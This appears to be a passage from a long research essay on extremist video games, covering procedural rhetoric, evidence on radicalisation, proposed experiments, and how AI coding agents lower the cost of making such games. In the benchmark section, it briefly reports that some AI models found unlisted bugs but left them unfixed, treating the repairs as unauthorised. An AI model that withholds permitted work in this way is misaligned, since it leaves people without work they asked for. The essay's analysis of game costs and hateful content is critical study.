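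When the player loses, the game shows a message that Western society has fallen, along with propaganda videos. One of them, according to Raw Story, uses real footage of Black attackers torturing a disabled white teenager in 2017. Other clips show a transgender child, and a woman labelled as Jewish talking about multiculturalism in Europe. The videos are ordinary film propaganda, but showing them after a loss presents the footage as the result of the player's failure to kill enough people. Players see the videos only when they lose, so the weakest players see the most of them. Frustrated players may also just want to start again rather than watch.

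### New pictures or new rules

Bogost criticizes many political games for putting a political theme on old rules without making the rules support the argument. Such a "skin" works better when the rules fit the theme. Treanor and colleagues contrast two election games. One turned a Toronto mayoral race into *Pac-Man* because voters knew the game, though its rules had little to do with elections. The other turned a race in New York into *Donkey Kong*, where climbing past falling barrels resembles a campaign with one obstacle after another.

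Even a crude skin can reinforce what players already think. In *Tax Invaders*, which the US Republican Party published in 2004, George W. Bush's head shoots down John Kerry's tax plans as if they were alien invaders. Bogost found the game extremely crude, but he thought it illustrated a metaphor that conservatives already used, taxation as an attack on their property. If Robinson and Whittaker are right that extremist games mostly reach sympathisers, a skin may be enough for their makers' purposes.

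Reskinning an existing game takes new artwork, some text and the judgment to pick a game that fits. Making a game whose rules express an argument takes much more design skill. The designer must work out what causes what, turn that into rules, and adjust them until the best way to win demonstrates the point. Even then, players may misread it. Treanor and colleagues note that many players took *The McDonald's Videogame* to be about how hard it is to run a multinational company.

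*KZ Manager* falls in between. Its trading loop was familiar, and JTA's *Neo-Nazi Computer Games Now Are Big Hit in West Germany* reported that makers of such games were adapting North American programs. But someone had to decide that the public in the game would reward killing, and that rule conveys much of the ideology.

### What players do with the rules

The best-known criticism of procedural rhetoric is Miguel Sicart's "Against Procedurality" (2011). Sicart objects that Bogost's approach locates a game's meaning entirely in its rules, so the player only carries them out and receives the message. He argues that meaning arises when particular people play, for their own reasons and in their own circumstances.

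*Sicart's 'Against Procedurality'*, a reply to the article, answers that the core idea is only that people can build arguments into simulations. The psychologist Robert Abelson had done so in a program that imitated the 1964 presidential candidate Barry Goldwater and blamed communists for any event it was given. The reply also points out a tension in Sicart's complaint that preachy games leave the player nothing to contribute, since this could only be true if rules do convey a message. Bogost doesn't ignore the player either, since he writes that a liberal could play *Tax Invaders* critically and learn how conservatives think about tax.

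Evidence from extremist audiences partly supports Sicart's view. *Neo-Nazis are making their own video games* describes a 2007 shooter in which an American hero kills Muslims. Some people take it as a comment on US foreign policy, but users of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront recommended it to each other. The game's rules were the same for both audiences. *Military Videogames and the Future of Ideological Warfare* makes a similar point about developers, who set a game's agenda but partly lose control of it once people start playing.

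Still, interpretation has limits. A player can despise the commandant in *KZ Manager*, but can't keep the camp open and spare the prisoners. Bogost also has some experimental support. *Procedural Arguments of Persuasive Games*, by Jacobs, Werning and colleagues, tested 241 people and found that stronger procedural rhetoric made a game more persuasive.

### How playing might change someone

Researchers and campaigners have suggested several ways these games could influence people. These explanations predict different results, so experiments could distinguish between them.

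Identification means coming to see things as the character does. If it helps a game change players' views, someone who plays the attacker should change their views more than someone who watches a recording of the same session. The effect should also weaken when players know the game is propaganda. King (2015) argues that players yield to a game as it absorbs them and regain their distance once they recognise it as persuasion.

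Repetition could influence players even if they feel no sympathy for the character. Selepak suggests that racist games let people who already hold racist views practise "aggressive scripts", meaning learned patterns of response. If so, the effect should grow with hours played, and a crude skin should have about as much effect as a cleverly designed system, because the player repeats the same action in both.

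The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *How The Far-Right Spreads Hate Through Gaming* claims that extremists use games to desensitise players to hateful material. Players should then react less strongly to the next slur or killing, perhaps without agreeing with it any more than before, so a survey of beliefs could miss the change. The far-right podcaster Christopher Cantwell promoted *Angry Goy II* with the opposite claim, that it let people vent their frustrations on a computer instead of on human beings. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but one experiment could test both claims, since players should come away less hostile if he was right.

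Humour may lower players' resistance to a game's ideology because people don't argue with what they take for a joke. If so, the effect should be largest among players who would reject a serious version, and almost absent among committed racists, who already accept the message.

If games convey ideology through group bonding, the influence comes from the other players rather than the game's content. People who play alone should then change little, and a group should bond just as much over an ordinary shooter. That would fit the neo-Nazi teenagers on Roblox, who mostly used the platform as a place to meet.

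People may also buy, share or make these games to signal loyalty. Some of the intended audience suspected that *Angry Goy II* was an FBI trap, and sharing a game despite such a risk shows more commitment than sharing a harmless meme. If signalling is the main motive, many people should download these games but few should play them for long, and playing should hardly change their views, which were already settled. Making a game shows commitment partly because it is hard work, so if an AI system does the work, a finished game will impress other extremists less.

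## Whether playing extremist games radicalises people

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measured people's beliefs after they played a game made by extremists. The proposed explanations, including identification, repetition and humour, are therefore untested on these games. Researchers have mostly studied the games' content, so what we know about effects comes from research on related media, such as Islamic State videos, educational games and commercial shooters.

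A few surveys have counted players. JTA's *Groups Urge Germany and Austria to Crack Down on Neo-Nazi Games* reported that in a 1991 Austrian newspaper poll, 22 percent of high school students in Graz and Linz had played neo-Nazi games. Tes' *Neo-Nazis distribute Auschwitz video games* reported that a few years later, researchers at the University of Regensburg in Germany surveyed 165 children and found that at least seven, about 4 percent, had got hold of such games. Helmut Lukesch, a psychology professor there, said that the distributors were building a world view that children could not protect themselves from. He may have been right, but the surveys only showed that children had been exposed to the games.

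### Recruits or the converted

Many writers on extremist games treat them as recruiting tools, and Robinson and Whittaker collect several examples. In *Muslim Mali* (2013), the player flies a plane for al-Qaeda's North African branch, and the terrorism scholar Gabriel Weimann saw the game as an attempt to lure children to the group's ideology. A Hezbollah representative said *Special Force* would introduce young people to "the resistance".

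Robinson and Whittaker think the claim that extremist games radicalise players overstates the power of propaganda. They compare it to the "hypodermic needle" theory, a discredited idea in communications research that messages inject opinions into a passive audience. The French theorist Jacques Ellul argued instead that propaganda works on opinions people already hold and tries to get them to act. Charlie Winter, who studied Islamic State's output, found that most of it reported on events in the caliphate for people already committed to the group. Extremist games also rely on prior knowledge. The neo-Nazi *ZOG's Nightmare* (2006) never explains that "ZOG" stands for "Zionist Occupied Government", and few people outside the movement would recognise the acronym.

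Robinson and Whittaker accept that a game can have several audiences. Some players are curious or critical gamers. Others might enjoy the shooting, wonder about the symbols and look up the movement, which would amount to recruiting outsiders. Robinson and Whittaker think the makers are more likely aiming at committed members and at sympathisers on the movement's edge. But they studied the games' content and the places that sold them, which is better evidence of the makers' intended audience than of who played. They say researchers urgently need to study the players.

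The Austrian poll is hard to reconcile with their view. Even if the true share of players was half what the poll found, about one student in ten had played these games, far more than can have belonged to a neo-Nazi movement. The games were free and easy to copy, so they could spread through a school, whereas a white power record label sold *Ethnic Cleansing* by mail order. Who plays an extremist game may depend more on how it circulates than on its maker's intended audience.

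Miron Lakomy's 2017 study of jihadist games also focuses on how the games were made and what they contain. According to Robinson and Whittaker, he found that the groups had made only a few of the games, and that most were mods taken from hobbyists or built independently on commercial titles. They suggest that supporters may make such games mainly to socialise with each other. GNET wrote in 2020 that research had not established whether extremist games radicalise people or only make the groups behind them look "cool", and this is still unknown.

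Even if the games mostly reach people who already hold extremist views, they could still be dangerous. Berger's analysis of *The Turner Diaries*, which Robinson and Whittaker use as their model, explains why. The novel's author, William Pierce, assumes that readers already think of themselves as white above all else, and argues that violence is the rational next step. He makes no effort to persuade them of racism, though he knew how to be less off-putting, having founded the National Alliance as a subtler alternative to the American Nazi Party. In McCauley and Moskalenko's terms, he tries to move people who have already climbed the opinion pyramid up the action pyramid. A game that did this might leave its players' stated beliefs unchanged.

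### Videos, news and other propaganda

Wolfowicz and colleagues provide the best summary of how propaganda affects individuals. Their estimate of 0.08 of a standard deviation, from 12 samples totalling 3,196 people, is the closest available to an experimental one. An effect of that size would move an average person from 50th to about 53rd place in a group of 100 ranked from least to most supportive of political violence.

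However, most of those people saw nothing made by extremists. Wolfowicz and colleagues explain that two of the four research teams used violent political messages or slanted news stories, and a third used clips from action films and coverage of protests. Only one team showed participants real extremist propaganda, an Islamic State video of about six minutes. None of them used a game. Three of the four measured support for violence with unvalidated questions, and none reported measuring participants' views beforehand.

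The reviewers also checked whether propaganda affects aggressive people more. For participants with aggressive personalities, the estimate rose to 0.13, with a margin of error that only just excluded zero. The reviewers called the difference negligible. These experiments therefore found no group that a single exposure strongly affects, but they included too few aggressive people, and used too mild a stimulus, to rule one out.

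Surveys that ask people what they have seen online give much larger numbers. In nine samples with 21,422 people, those who had come across radical content were more likely to justify violence, with a correlation of 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for seeking out such content was 0.22. For actual involvement in radical violence, the correlations were 0.23 for coming across the content and 0.28 for seeking it out. Watching television had a correlation of 0.01 and time spent online 0.05, so the kind of content matters more than the medium.

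A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between two equal groups, roughly six times the experimental effect. One possible reason for the difference is that exposure builds up, since someone who follows extremist channels for a year sees far more than six minutes of video. Another is that people who already favour violence seek out content that agrees with them. We can't tell which from the surveys, because 45 of the 49 observational studies measured exposure and beliefs at a single point in time. Two followed people over time but examined different factors, so the reviewers couldn't combine their results. The reviewers rated most of the research as low quality.

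Asking extremists doesn't help much. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite interviews with dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders, who said that the media had hardly affected their own beliefs but had turned other people against their group. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, and most people show it. Offenders may be mistaken when they deny that propaganda influenced them, and they may also blame propaganda to reduce their own responsibility.

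### Games that change minds

Games can change what people think about a subject. *Video Games and Attitude Change* (Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues, 2023) combined research on narrative games and found an average effect of 0.24 of a standard deviation on stated attitudes towards the topic, across 101 results. That would move the average person from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. For implicit attitudes, which researchers infer instead of asking about them, the effect was 0.36 across 18 results.

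These effects are at least three times the size of the one in the propaganda experiments, but the two sets of studies measured different attitudes, so this doesn't mean games persuade better than videos. It is presumably easier to change someone's opinion of a historical event than their opinion of killing civilians.

In *Can video games change attitudes towards history?*, Kolek, Šisler and colleagues tested an educational game about the persecution of an ethnic group, the Sudeten Germans, who were expelled from Czechoslovakia after the Second World War. Compared with a control group, players became more critical of the expulsion, by 0.34 of a standard deviation on general questions and 0.53 on specific ones. At the later follow-up, the specific change was still 0.44, but the general change had shrunk to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant. Players' views changed most on whether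 the expulsion had been fair. Their implicit attitudes didn't change.

If a game can make people more sympathetic to an expelled minority, another could presumably make them less so. But the Czech game encouraged a view that most people would consider decent, whereas a game that celebrates murder has to persuade players against their conscience and despite the disapproval of people they know.

The role the player takes may also matter. In the experiment described in *PeaceMaker*, 69 people played the game of that name as either the Palestinian president or the Israeli prime minister, responding to events with diplomatic, economic and military decisions. Those who played the Palestinian president reported more favourable attitudes towards Palestinians afterwards, as one would expect if players identify with the character they control. However, the sample was small and the game rewards compromise.

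*Playing below the poverty line* reports two studies which suggest that games made to persuade can fail or backfire. In the first, playing a game about living in poverty had no effect on attitudes to poor people, but watching someone else play it increased sympathy and support for government help. In the second, some players became less sympathetic, which the researchers traced to a stronger belief that people can control whether they are poor. This seems plausible, because a player who can win by making good choices may conclude that poor people could do the same, whereas a spectator sees only the hardship.

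Watching had more effect than playing, the reverse of what the identification theory predicts. This means we can't assume that videos of extremist games affect people less than the games do, and the videos may have many times more viewers than the games have players. But one game about poverty is weak evidence, and people watching an attack re-enactment on TikTok are in a very different situation from volunteers watching a player run out of money.

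### Games with an ethnic enemy

The closest substitutes for an extremist game are commercial games in which the violent characters belong to a particular ethnic group. Researchers can use these without asking anyone to play neo-Nazi propaganda.

In an experiment reported by Medical Xpress (2013), participants played *Counter-Strike* with Arab terrorists, *Counter-Strike* with Russian terrorists, or a golf game. They then filled in questionnaires and drew a "typical" Arab and a "typical" Caucasian man and woman. Raters scored the drawings for emotion, stereotypical appearance and weapons. Hostility to Arabs was higher after either version of *Counter-Strike* than after golf. Because the Russian version couldn't have taught players anything about Arabs, the theme of terrorism probably brought to mind a stereotype they already had, much as Ellul would have predicted.

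In another experiment, at Ohio State University, 126 white students played a violent game as a black or a white character, according to The Daily Beast's *Can a Video Game Make You Racist?* (2014). Those who had played as the black character later linked black faces with negative words more readily than the others, on a test of how quickly people pair the two, Medical Xpress (2014) reported. This is the opposite of what we would expect if controlling a character were enough to create sympathy for the character's group. The students seem to have absorbed the stereotype of the violent black man, even while acting it out themselves.

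Merely watching can have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Watching violent Black video game characters increases unconscious bias in White viewers* describes an experiment in which white viewers showed more unconscious bias after seeing a violent black character, but did not change their stated beliefs. Black viewers showed no significant change. The researchers think white participants may have suppressed racist answers because they knew how these would look. If so, questionnaires alone could miss an effect. But responding slightly more slowly on a word-pairing test is very different from supporting violence.

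Pacific Standard's *Violent Video Games May Exacerbate Ethnic Bias* describes an experiment by an Austrian team in which participants played a violent or a non-violent game and then competed against a computer they took for a person. The winner could blast the loser with noise. Men who had played the violent game gave the longest and loudest blasts when they believed the opponent was Serbian. Women were no more aggressive after the violent game, whoever they thought they were playing.

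*The Resident Evil study* (Ferguson, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) came closest to reproducing the situation in a racist shooter. The researchers randomly assigned 103 American students to play one of two horror games from the same series for 30 minutes. In one, set in Africa, most of the zombies were black, and in the other most were white. Participants then filled in a questionnaire on ethnocentrism (a preference for one's own ethnic group and dislike of others) and decided how long a woman who was secretly working with the researchers should keep her hand in painfully cold water.

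Shooting black zombies made no difference to ethnocentrism, either among all the students or among the white students alone. Students who had shot white zombies made white women endure an average of 10.2 seconds of cold water, compared with 6.2 seconds for students who had shot black zombies. For black women, the difference was less than a second. This pattern fell just short of statistical significance, and it came from the non-white participants. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that a game may slightly affect "prank-level" aggression but does not easily change deeper attitudes.

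Their experiment had only about 50 people in each group, though, so it could reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more. It is evidence against half an hour with black zombies making students much more racist, but it doesn't show that there is no effect. The games were also ordinary horror games in which the player is never meant to hate anyone, so the experiment is better evidence about race in commercial games than about *Ethnic Cleansing*.

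### The dispute over violent games

Nearly all extremist games are violent, so the debate about violent games and aggression is also relevant. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 participants, mostly aged 9 to 19, with three months to four years between measurements. After accounting for how aggressive participants were at the start, violent play predicted later physical aggression with a coefficient of 0.113. Taken at face value, violent games would explain about one percent of the differences in later aggression. The effect was largest among white participants and not significant among Hispanic participants, although the ethnic differences disappeared under one of the two statistical methods.

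Critics doubt even that one percent. In *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect on Aggressive Affect*, Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) cite a 2020 meta-analysis of long-term studies by Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson among those that found little or no association. They add that much of the research behind such meta-analyses used poor methods, and a meta-analysis can't be better than the studies in it.

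Researchers who study violent games and aggression disagree less about the size of the effect than about its meaning. Both sides find effects close to zero. Prescott and colleagues think a small effect is real if it survives a control for earlier aggression. Ferguson, who also worked on the *Resident Evil* experiment and other sceptical studies, regards many very small effects as the kind of noise that appears whenever researchers correlate one questionnaire with another. The evidence doesn't rule out either view, and study design doesn't settle the question, because both sides pooled studies that followed young people over time.

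The dispute over whether violent games make players aggressive doesn't matter very much for extremist games. The aggression in these studies is mostly the kind that would get a teenager into trouble at school, and every commercial shooter shares whatever effect the violence has. An extremist game can do additional harm only through its choice of victims and its claim that they deserve it, and research on ordinary shooters can't measure the effect of either.

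### Who chooses to play

The latest survey on games and extremism shows how hard it is to tell whether contact with extremists changes players' attitudes or whether players with those attitudes seek out the contact. *Video games aren't major engines for extremist radicalization, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey of 395 gamers in India, mostly men, with an average age of 21. About 34 percent said far-right recruiters had approached them while gaming, and 31 percent said far-left recruiters had. Most said this happened rarely or never, and very few had agreed to join. Those who had met far-right recruiters scored higher on hostile sexism and aggression. Contact with far-left recruiters was associated with such attitudes only among people who already held authoritarian left-wing views.

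The survey can't fully support the headline. A third of gamers is not a small share, and we would expect few people to join even if recruitment through games were a serious problem, because joining an extremist group is rare everywhere. The link with sexism is equally hard to interpret. Recruiters may make players more sexist, or they may approach players who are already making sexist remarks. The survey was done at a single point in time, and it concerned recruiters in ordinary games, not games made by extremists.

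The problem is worse for extremist games because people have to seek them out. Suppose a country has a million young people, of whom 10,000 think that violence for their cause is justified. An extremist game attracts 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the other 990,000, and has no effect on anyone. A survey would still find that half of the players justify violence, compared with 0.8 percent of everyone else, so the game would look like very powerful propaganda.

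The pattern of attacks would look just as suspicious. Suppose that one in 1,000 of those who justify violence eventually commits an attack, and that players are no more likely to do so than others with the same views. Two of the ten attackers would then have played the game. Players would make up 0.4 percent of the young people but 20 percent of the attackers, and journalists would notice. Yet 3,998 of the 4,000 players would never attack anybody, and the game would have caused none of the attacks.

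The invented numbers follow a real pattern, since most people with radical ideas never act on them. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, ask why this is so, and why most people in the same circumstances as a radical do not become radical. One suggested answer is that many risk factors add up and interact. If so, looking for the one game, video or website that turned somebody into a terrorist makes little sense, and the presence of a game on an attacker's computer is, by itself, weak evidence that the game radicalised them.

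### Columbine

The best-known case is the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School in Colorado, where two students murdered 13 people. One of them had made levels for *Doom*, and the press blamed the game. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund write that playing it did not contribute to the killers' radicalisation, and credit the journalist Dave Cullen with debunking the idea in his book *Columbine*. Cullen attributes the attack mainly to the killers' psychology, describing one as a psychopath and the other as suicidally depressed.

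The case for blaming *Doom* for Eric Harris's part in the Columbine massacre rests on a weak coincidence, since millions of other people played the game and many of them also made levels for it. Harris's levels were science fiction, so it is hard to see what they could have taught him about murdering his classmates. Nobody can prove that the game had no influence on him, but Cullen's account explains the massacre better than Harris's interest in making levels does.

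Columbine does show another way a game can matter. The killer's levels still attract people who fantasise about school shootings, because he made them. An experiment on *Doom* would not detect this kind of influence, and a game that re-enacts the shooting raises the same issue more obviously. We have no evidence that playing such a re-enactment has made anyone more likely to carry out an attack, but that should not reassure us, because nobody has looked properly.

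The strongest example suggesting that propaganda radicalises people comes from print. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that researchers have linked *The Turner Diaries* to several terrorists, including the Oklahoma City bomber. This is better evidence than exists for any game, because the novel describes the kind of attack that followed. But many thousands of people must have read it without carrying out an attack, and the bomber may have liked the book because he already agreed with it. We can be confident that the book inspired him and that he imitated it, but not that he would have been peaceful without it.

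### Small averages and rare attacks

Extremist games can cause occasional serious harm even if their average effect is small, as the invented country shows. Suppose the game now leads one of the 2,000 players who already justified violence to carry out an attack. The average change in belief among the players is still zero, because even this person's opinions stayed the same. A researcher who surveyed 300 players at random would have a 7.5 percent chance of including the future attacker, and even then the questionnaire would reveal nothing. The number of attackers would rise from ten to eleven, which nobody could distinguish from normal yearly variation.

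People could die in that attack, so one case in 4,000 may well be worth preventing. But the same reasoning applies to any novel, song or news report. It explains why the experiments cannot rule out rare harm, but gives no reason to think that a particular game causes it. That claim needs more specific evidence, such as dated messages in which an attacker describes what he took from a game, or a plan that copies one.

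Even good evidence on beliefs would have limits. If a game made 50 more people justify violence, that would be bad in itself, even if none of them ever became violent. They might harass their neighbours, or vote and raise children according to those beliefs. Research that counts only attackers would miss nearly all the damage that targeted hate does without terrorism.

### Experiments that would settle more

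Researchers could run a better study without exposing anyone to neo-Nazi games. They could write a game set in an imaginary country, in which the player attacks an invented minority. Wolfowicz and colleagues mention two precedents in radicalisation research, one experiment with a fictional extremist website and another in which participants imagined belonging to a fictional ethnic minority, though neither tested the effect of media exposure.

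Researchers would randomly assign adult volunteers to one of four groups. The first would play the hateful game, the second would watch a recording of somebody playing it, the third would play the same game with robots as targets, and the fourth would play something peaceful. Comparing the first two groups would test whether playing has a different effect from watching. Comparing the first and third would separate the effect of the ideology from that of the shooting, which research on commercial shooters has never done. Participants would answer validated questions about violence before playing, straight afterwards and some weeks later. They would play several times, because a single half-hour session is not expected to radicalise anyone.

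The groups would have to be much larger than usual. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.24, the average for narrative games, a study needs about 270 people in each group. For an effect of 0.08 it needs about 2,450 in each, or nearly 10,000 across four groups. That would be expensive, but defensible given that governments are already making policy on the assumption that they know the answer.

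The main ethical worry is that the game might radicalise participants. Researchers could exclude volunteers who already support violence, stop the experiment if attitudes moved sharply, and explain the game's techniques to everyone at the end. This debriefing could include playing *Radicalise*, a game that exposes players to severely weakened versions of recruiters' methods so that they learn to recognise them. *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* reports a preregistered randomised trial of *Radicalise* with 291 people, in which one task was to judge how manipulative fictitious WhatsApp messages were.

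Nobody already hates an invented minority, so if Ellul is right that propaganda depends on existing prejudice, an experiment that uses one would underestimate what a real game does to a real audience. Researchers would therefore also need to find adults who already play extremist games and question them repeatedly over a year or two, without giving them anything new to play. This would at least show whether their beliefs hardened before or after they found the games. It would also be the first study of the players the debate is about, though many of them would refuse to take part and some would lie.

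Neither study could measure terrorism, because it is too rare. To study it, researchers would have to start with convicted attackers and compare them with people who held the same views but never used violence. One of the studies on behavioural radicalisation that Wolfowicz and colleagues reviewed did this with information from public sources. Police and courts often hold the attackers' computers, which show what they installed, when they installed it and how long they played. Gaming records for the comparison group are harder to get, since the police have no legitimate reason to collect them from people who have committed no crime.

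## What a game costs to make and how generative tools change the cost

How many extremist games there will be depends partly on what a game costs to make, so it can't be predicted from studies of players. Generative tools cut some of these costs far more than others.

### The parts of production

Designers decide what the player does, what the rules reward and how hard each level is. Programmers turn those decisions into code, and artists make the characters, places and menus. A game also needs music, sound effects and voices, as well as writing, including the dialogue and the sales page. Translation makes it playable in other languages. Testers play the game repeatedly to find faults and adjust the difficulty. Upkeep after release, such as fixing faults that players report or that a new browser causes, is not part of the production cost, but a game that nobody maintains eventually stops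 working.

Extremists have usually found ways to avoid some of this work. Gerhard Lauck's copy of *Pac-Man* needed almost no design. The National Alliance already had music for *Ethnic Cleansing* because it owned a record label. Costs were hardest to avoid for a group that, like Hezbollah, wanted original games and a foreign audience.

### Free engines, modding kits and asset stores

*Ethnic Cleansing* ran on Genesis3D, a free engine from the late 1990s. The ETGD's counts rise from less than one title a year before 2000 to four a year in the following decade. This seems to reflect the savings from such engines, but the spread of home internet access in the same years may also have contributed, because it gave hobbyists somewhere to put their games and left traces that researchers could find two decades later.

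Modding kits saved more work than engines did. By the mid-1990s players were sharing level editors for *Wolfenstein 3D* and *Doom*, and in 1998 the developer Valve included one with its shooter *Half-Life*. People who mod a game can reuse its rules, pictures, sounds and testing, and have to replace only the parts that convey their message. This let amateurs turn *Wolfenstein 3D* into a white supremacist game as early as 1996.

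The years around 2010 offer a better test of whether cheaper tools lead to more extremist games. Unity, an engine that professionals also use, came out in a free edition in 2009, and its makers opened an online shop for ready-made characters, buildings and sounds in 2010. Yet the ETGD lists no more than five titles for any year from 2007 to 2015, though Thompson and Lamphere-Englund may have missed some, especially on sites that have since closed. Extremists had probably also found easier and cheaper forms of propaganda than games, since a meme takes minutes to make and YouTube hosts videos for free.

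The counts did rise in 2020, and again in 2023 and 2024, but coding agents can't be the reason. The search for titles ended in August 2024, when AI tools could supply a voice or a picture but couldn't yet build a whole game reliably. The historical record is therefore only weak evidence that the number of titles follows the cost of making them. Coding agents could still have more effect than Unity did, because Unity was free but took a beginner months to learn, and a coding agent replaces much of that learning.

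### What coding agents can build

Four studies have measured this. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build complete 2D games in Godot, a free engine, from a written description. *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had agents make browser games, nearly half of them in 3D, from a single request. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) set larger tasks, each modelled on part of a popular commercial game, and supplied no code or artwork. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had agents make specific additions or changes to existing Unity projects.

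| Test | Date | Tasks | Best score out of 100 | Model with that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | June 2026 | 140 | 41.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | August 2026 | 97 | 79.7 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Bai and colleagues | November 2026 | 108 | 64.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Zhou and colleagues | November 2026 | 77 | 72.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

These scores measure different things. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 41.5 in the June test and 62.0 in the August one. Luo and colleagues gave full marks only for work good enough to publish, and content and artwork made up 70 percent of the total. Nearly all the stronger agents produced games that launched, but the games were thin and looked unfinished. A score of 41.5 therefore doesn't mean that most of the games failed to run.

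Agents were better at game rules than at content or art. In the June test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55 for game mechanics, 39 for depth of content and 37 for art and presentation. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap. Across 15 models, games averaged 77.5 for the requested features but only 46.1 for extra mechanics, levels and variety. Claude Opus 5 scored 94.4 and 72.0 on these measures. Models did slightly worse on 3D games, averaging 60.1 overall, compared with 65.9 for 2D games.

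A game can also meet its description and still be poor to play. Bai and colleagues had people play two games made for the same task, without knowing which model had made each, and choose the better one. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored almost the same on the functional tests, 59.4 and 59.8, but GPT-6 Astra won 66 percent of its comparisons and Kimi K3 only 27 percent. Kimi K3 filled its games with far more objects, including an average of 13 downloaded 3D models per game, which may have clashed in scale and position. Developers have always had to adapt ready-made art to fit their games.

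The tests also leave out most of the design work. The descriptions by Bai and colleagues are 2,500 to 5,100 words long and specify the controls, the damage each attack does and the conditions for winning. An agent that turns one of them into a game replaces the programmer, but not the person who designed the game.

Testing is another weak point. Chen and colleagues planted 19 to 27 bugs in each of 50 game levels and told agents to repair them. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 39 out of 100 on a measure that counts only near-complete repairs. When the researchers withheld most of the bug descriptions, its average repair score fell by 7.6 points, and the worst-affected model's fell by 32.8. Some models detected unlisted bugs but did not fix them, treating the repairs as unauthorised. In another part of the study, agents improved existing games over six rounds of requests and scored lowest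 on average for difficulty balance and level design.

Newer models would probably do better in all four tests. None of the teams tested Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, or three of the strongest public models as of early December, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Bai and colleagues tested only four models, none from Anthropic or Google. Progress has been quick where researchers have measured it. In the August test, three successive versions of Claude Opus scored 62.0, 69.9 and 79.7.

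### The ports and mash-ups of autumn 2026

In the weeks after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, players began posting versions of old commercial games that ran in a web browser. Parker (2026), in *AI Vibe-Coding Just Hit The Video Game Industry Like An Avalanche*, attributes the surge to the new model's skill at decompilation, which means recovering readable source code from a finished program. Publishers responded by sending many takedown notices to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

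The mash-up videos, which lay one game over another, came from the same skill. According to VGC, the makers decompile both games and run them at the same time. When a player fires a bow in *Minecraft*, the *Minecraft* hero appears to fire it in the fantasy game *Elden Ring*. One mod maker who uses AI tools complained that the creators of these mash-ups contribute only the choice of games.

That complaint is relevant to cost. The ports and mash-ups look expensive because professional studios had already paid for their art, sound, levels and testing. The AI supplied only the code, which is what agents do best. Someone who asked the same model for an original game wouldn't get anything that looked like *Elden Ring*.

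Many of the ports were also of doubtful quality. AI-generated code had made it easy to release a port but not to maintain one, and *All My Hobbies Are Getting Slopped Up, And It's Exhausting* (Person, 2026) describes a flood of unmaintained projects. It also points out that a port can run without being faithful to the original. Luke Street, an experienced developer of such projects, wrote that AI speeds up the work considerably if people guide it and review the code.

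### A shooter made in a weekend

In October 2026 Pierre-Louis Biojout, who runs an AI company in San Francisco, released *Tenderloin Night Shift*, a multiplayer browser shooter set in the Tenderloin, a poor district of the city. According to *SF AI Founder's Zombie Shooter Game Turns Tenderloin Residents Into Targets* (Maxwell, 2026), players shot "zombie" versions of the residents, one of them drawn in the bent-over posture associated with fentanyl use. The game promoted no extremist cause, and its main targets were homeless and addicted people. Maxwell adds that it used racist tropes to depict Black characters.

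Biojout said that he had built the game in one weekend with AI coding tools and had never developed a game before. He also claimed to have earned $300 from advertising. He sells AI products, so he had reason to make both claims sound impressive. He had also already founded a technology company, so he was not a typical beginner. Still, a multiplayer 3D shooter with recognisable streets would once have been an ambitious project for an amateur, and nothing in the benchmark results makes it implausible that he built a rough version in a weekend.

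Residents and city leaders denounced the game, and Biojout apologised and removed it within days (Wilde, 2026, *Tech founder vibe codes game about shooting 'zombies'*). Shortly afterwards the local artist Razelle Swimmer used AI to make a reply, *Defenderloin*, in which the player protects the same neighbourhood from robots that evict its tenants, and wins the robots over by throwing homemade magazines at them (Mak, 2026, *Artist Made Video Game Defends Tenderloin Against Techbro-bots*). Low production costs help critics as well as people who want to demean a group. Biojout had a name and a business to protect, whereas most makers of hateful games are anonymous and would have less reason to apologise.

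### A worked example

Suppose a group wants an ordinary small shooter with five levels, in two languages, on a free engine, and hires competent freelancers at $25 an hour. The hours below are assumptions, because the benchmarks measure the quality of what agents make, not the time people save. The benchmarks do give some idea of which tasks should see the largest drop in hours.

The AI fees are easier to estimate. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra read about 5 million tokens of new text for an average game (a token is a word or part of one), re-read about 200 million tokens of its earlier work, and typically wrote about half a million. At assumed prices of $5, $0.50 and $30 per million tokens, these cost $26, $100 and $16, or about $142 per game. Two attempts would cost a little under $300.

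| Part | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Cost without AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 40 | 30 | $1,000 | $750 |
| Code | 200 | 15 | $5,000 | $375 |
| Art | 140 | 35 | $3,500 | $875 |
| Sound | 40 | 8 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Writing | 20 | 4 | $500 | $100 |
| Translation | 20 | 3 | $500 | $75 |
| Testing | 60 | 40 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| AI fees | – | – | – | $300 |
| **First working copy** | **520** | **135** | **$13,000** | **$3,675** |
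| Upkeep in the first year | 40 | 25 | $1,000 | $625 |

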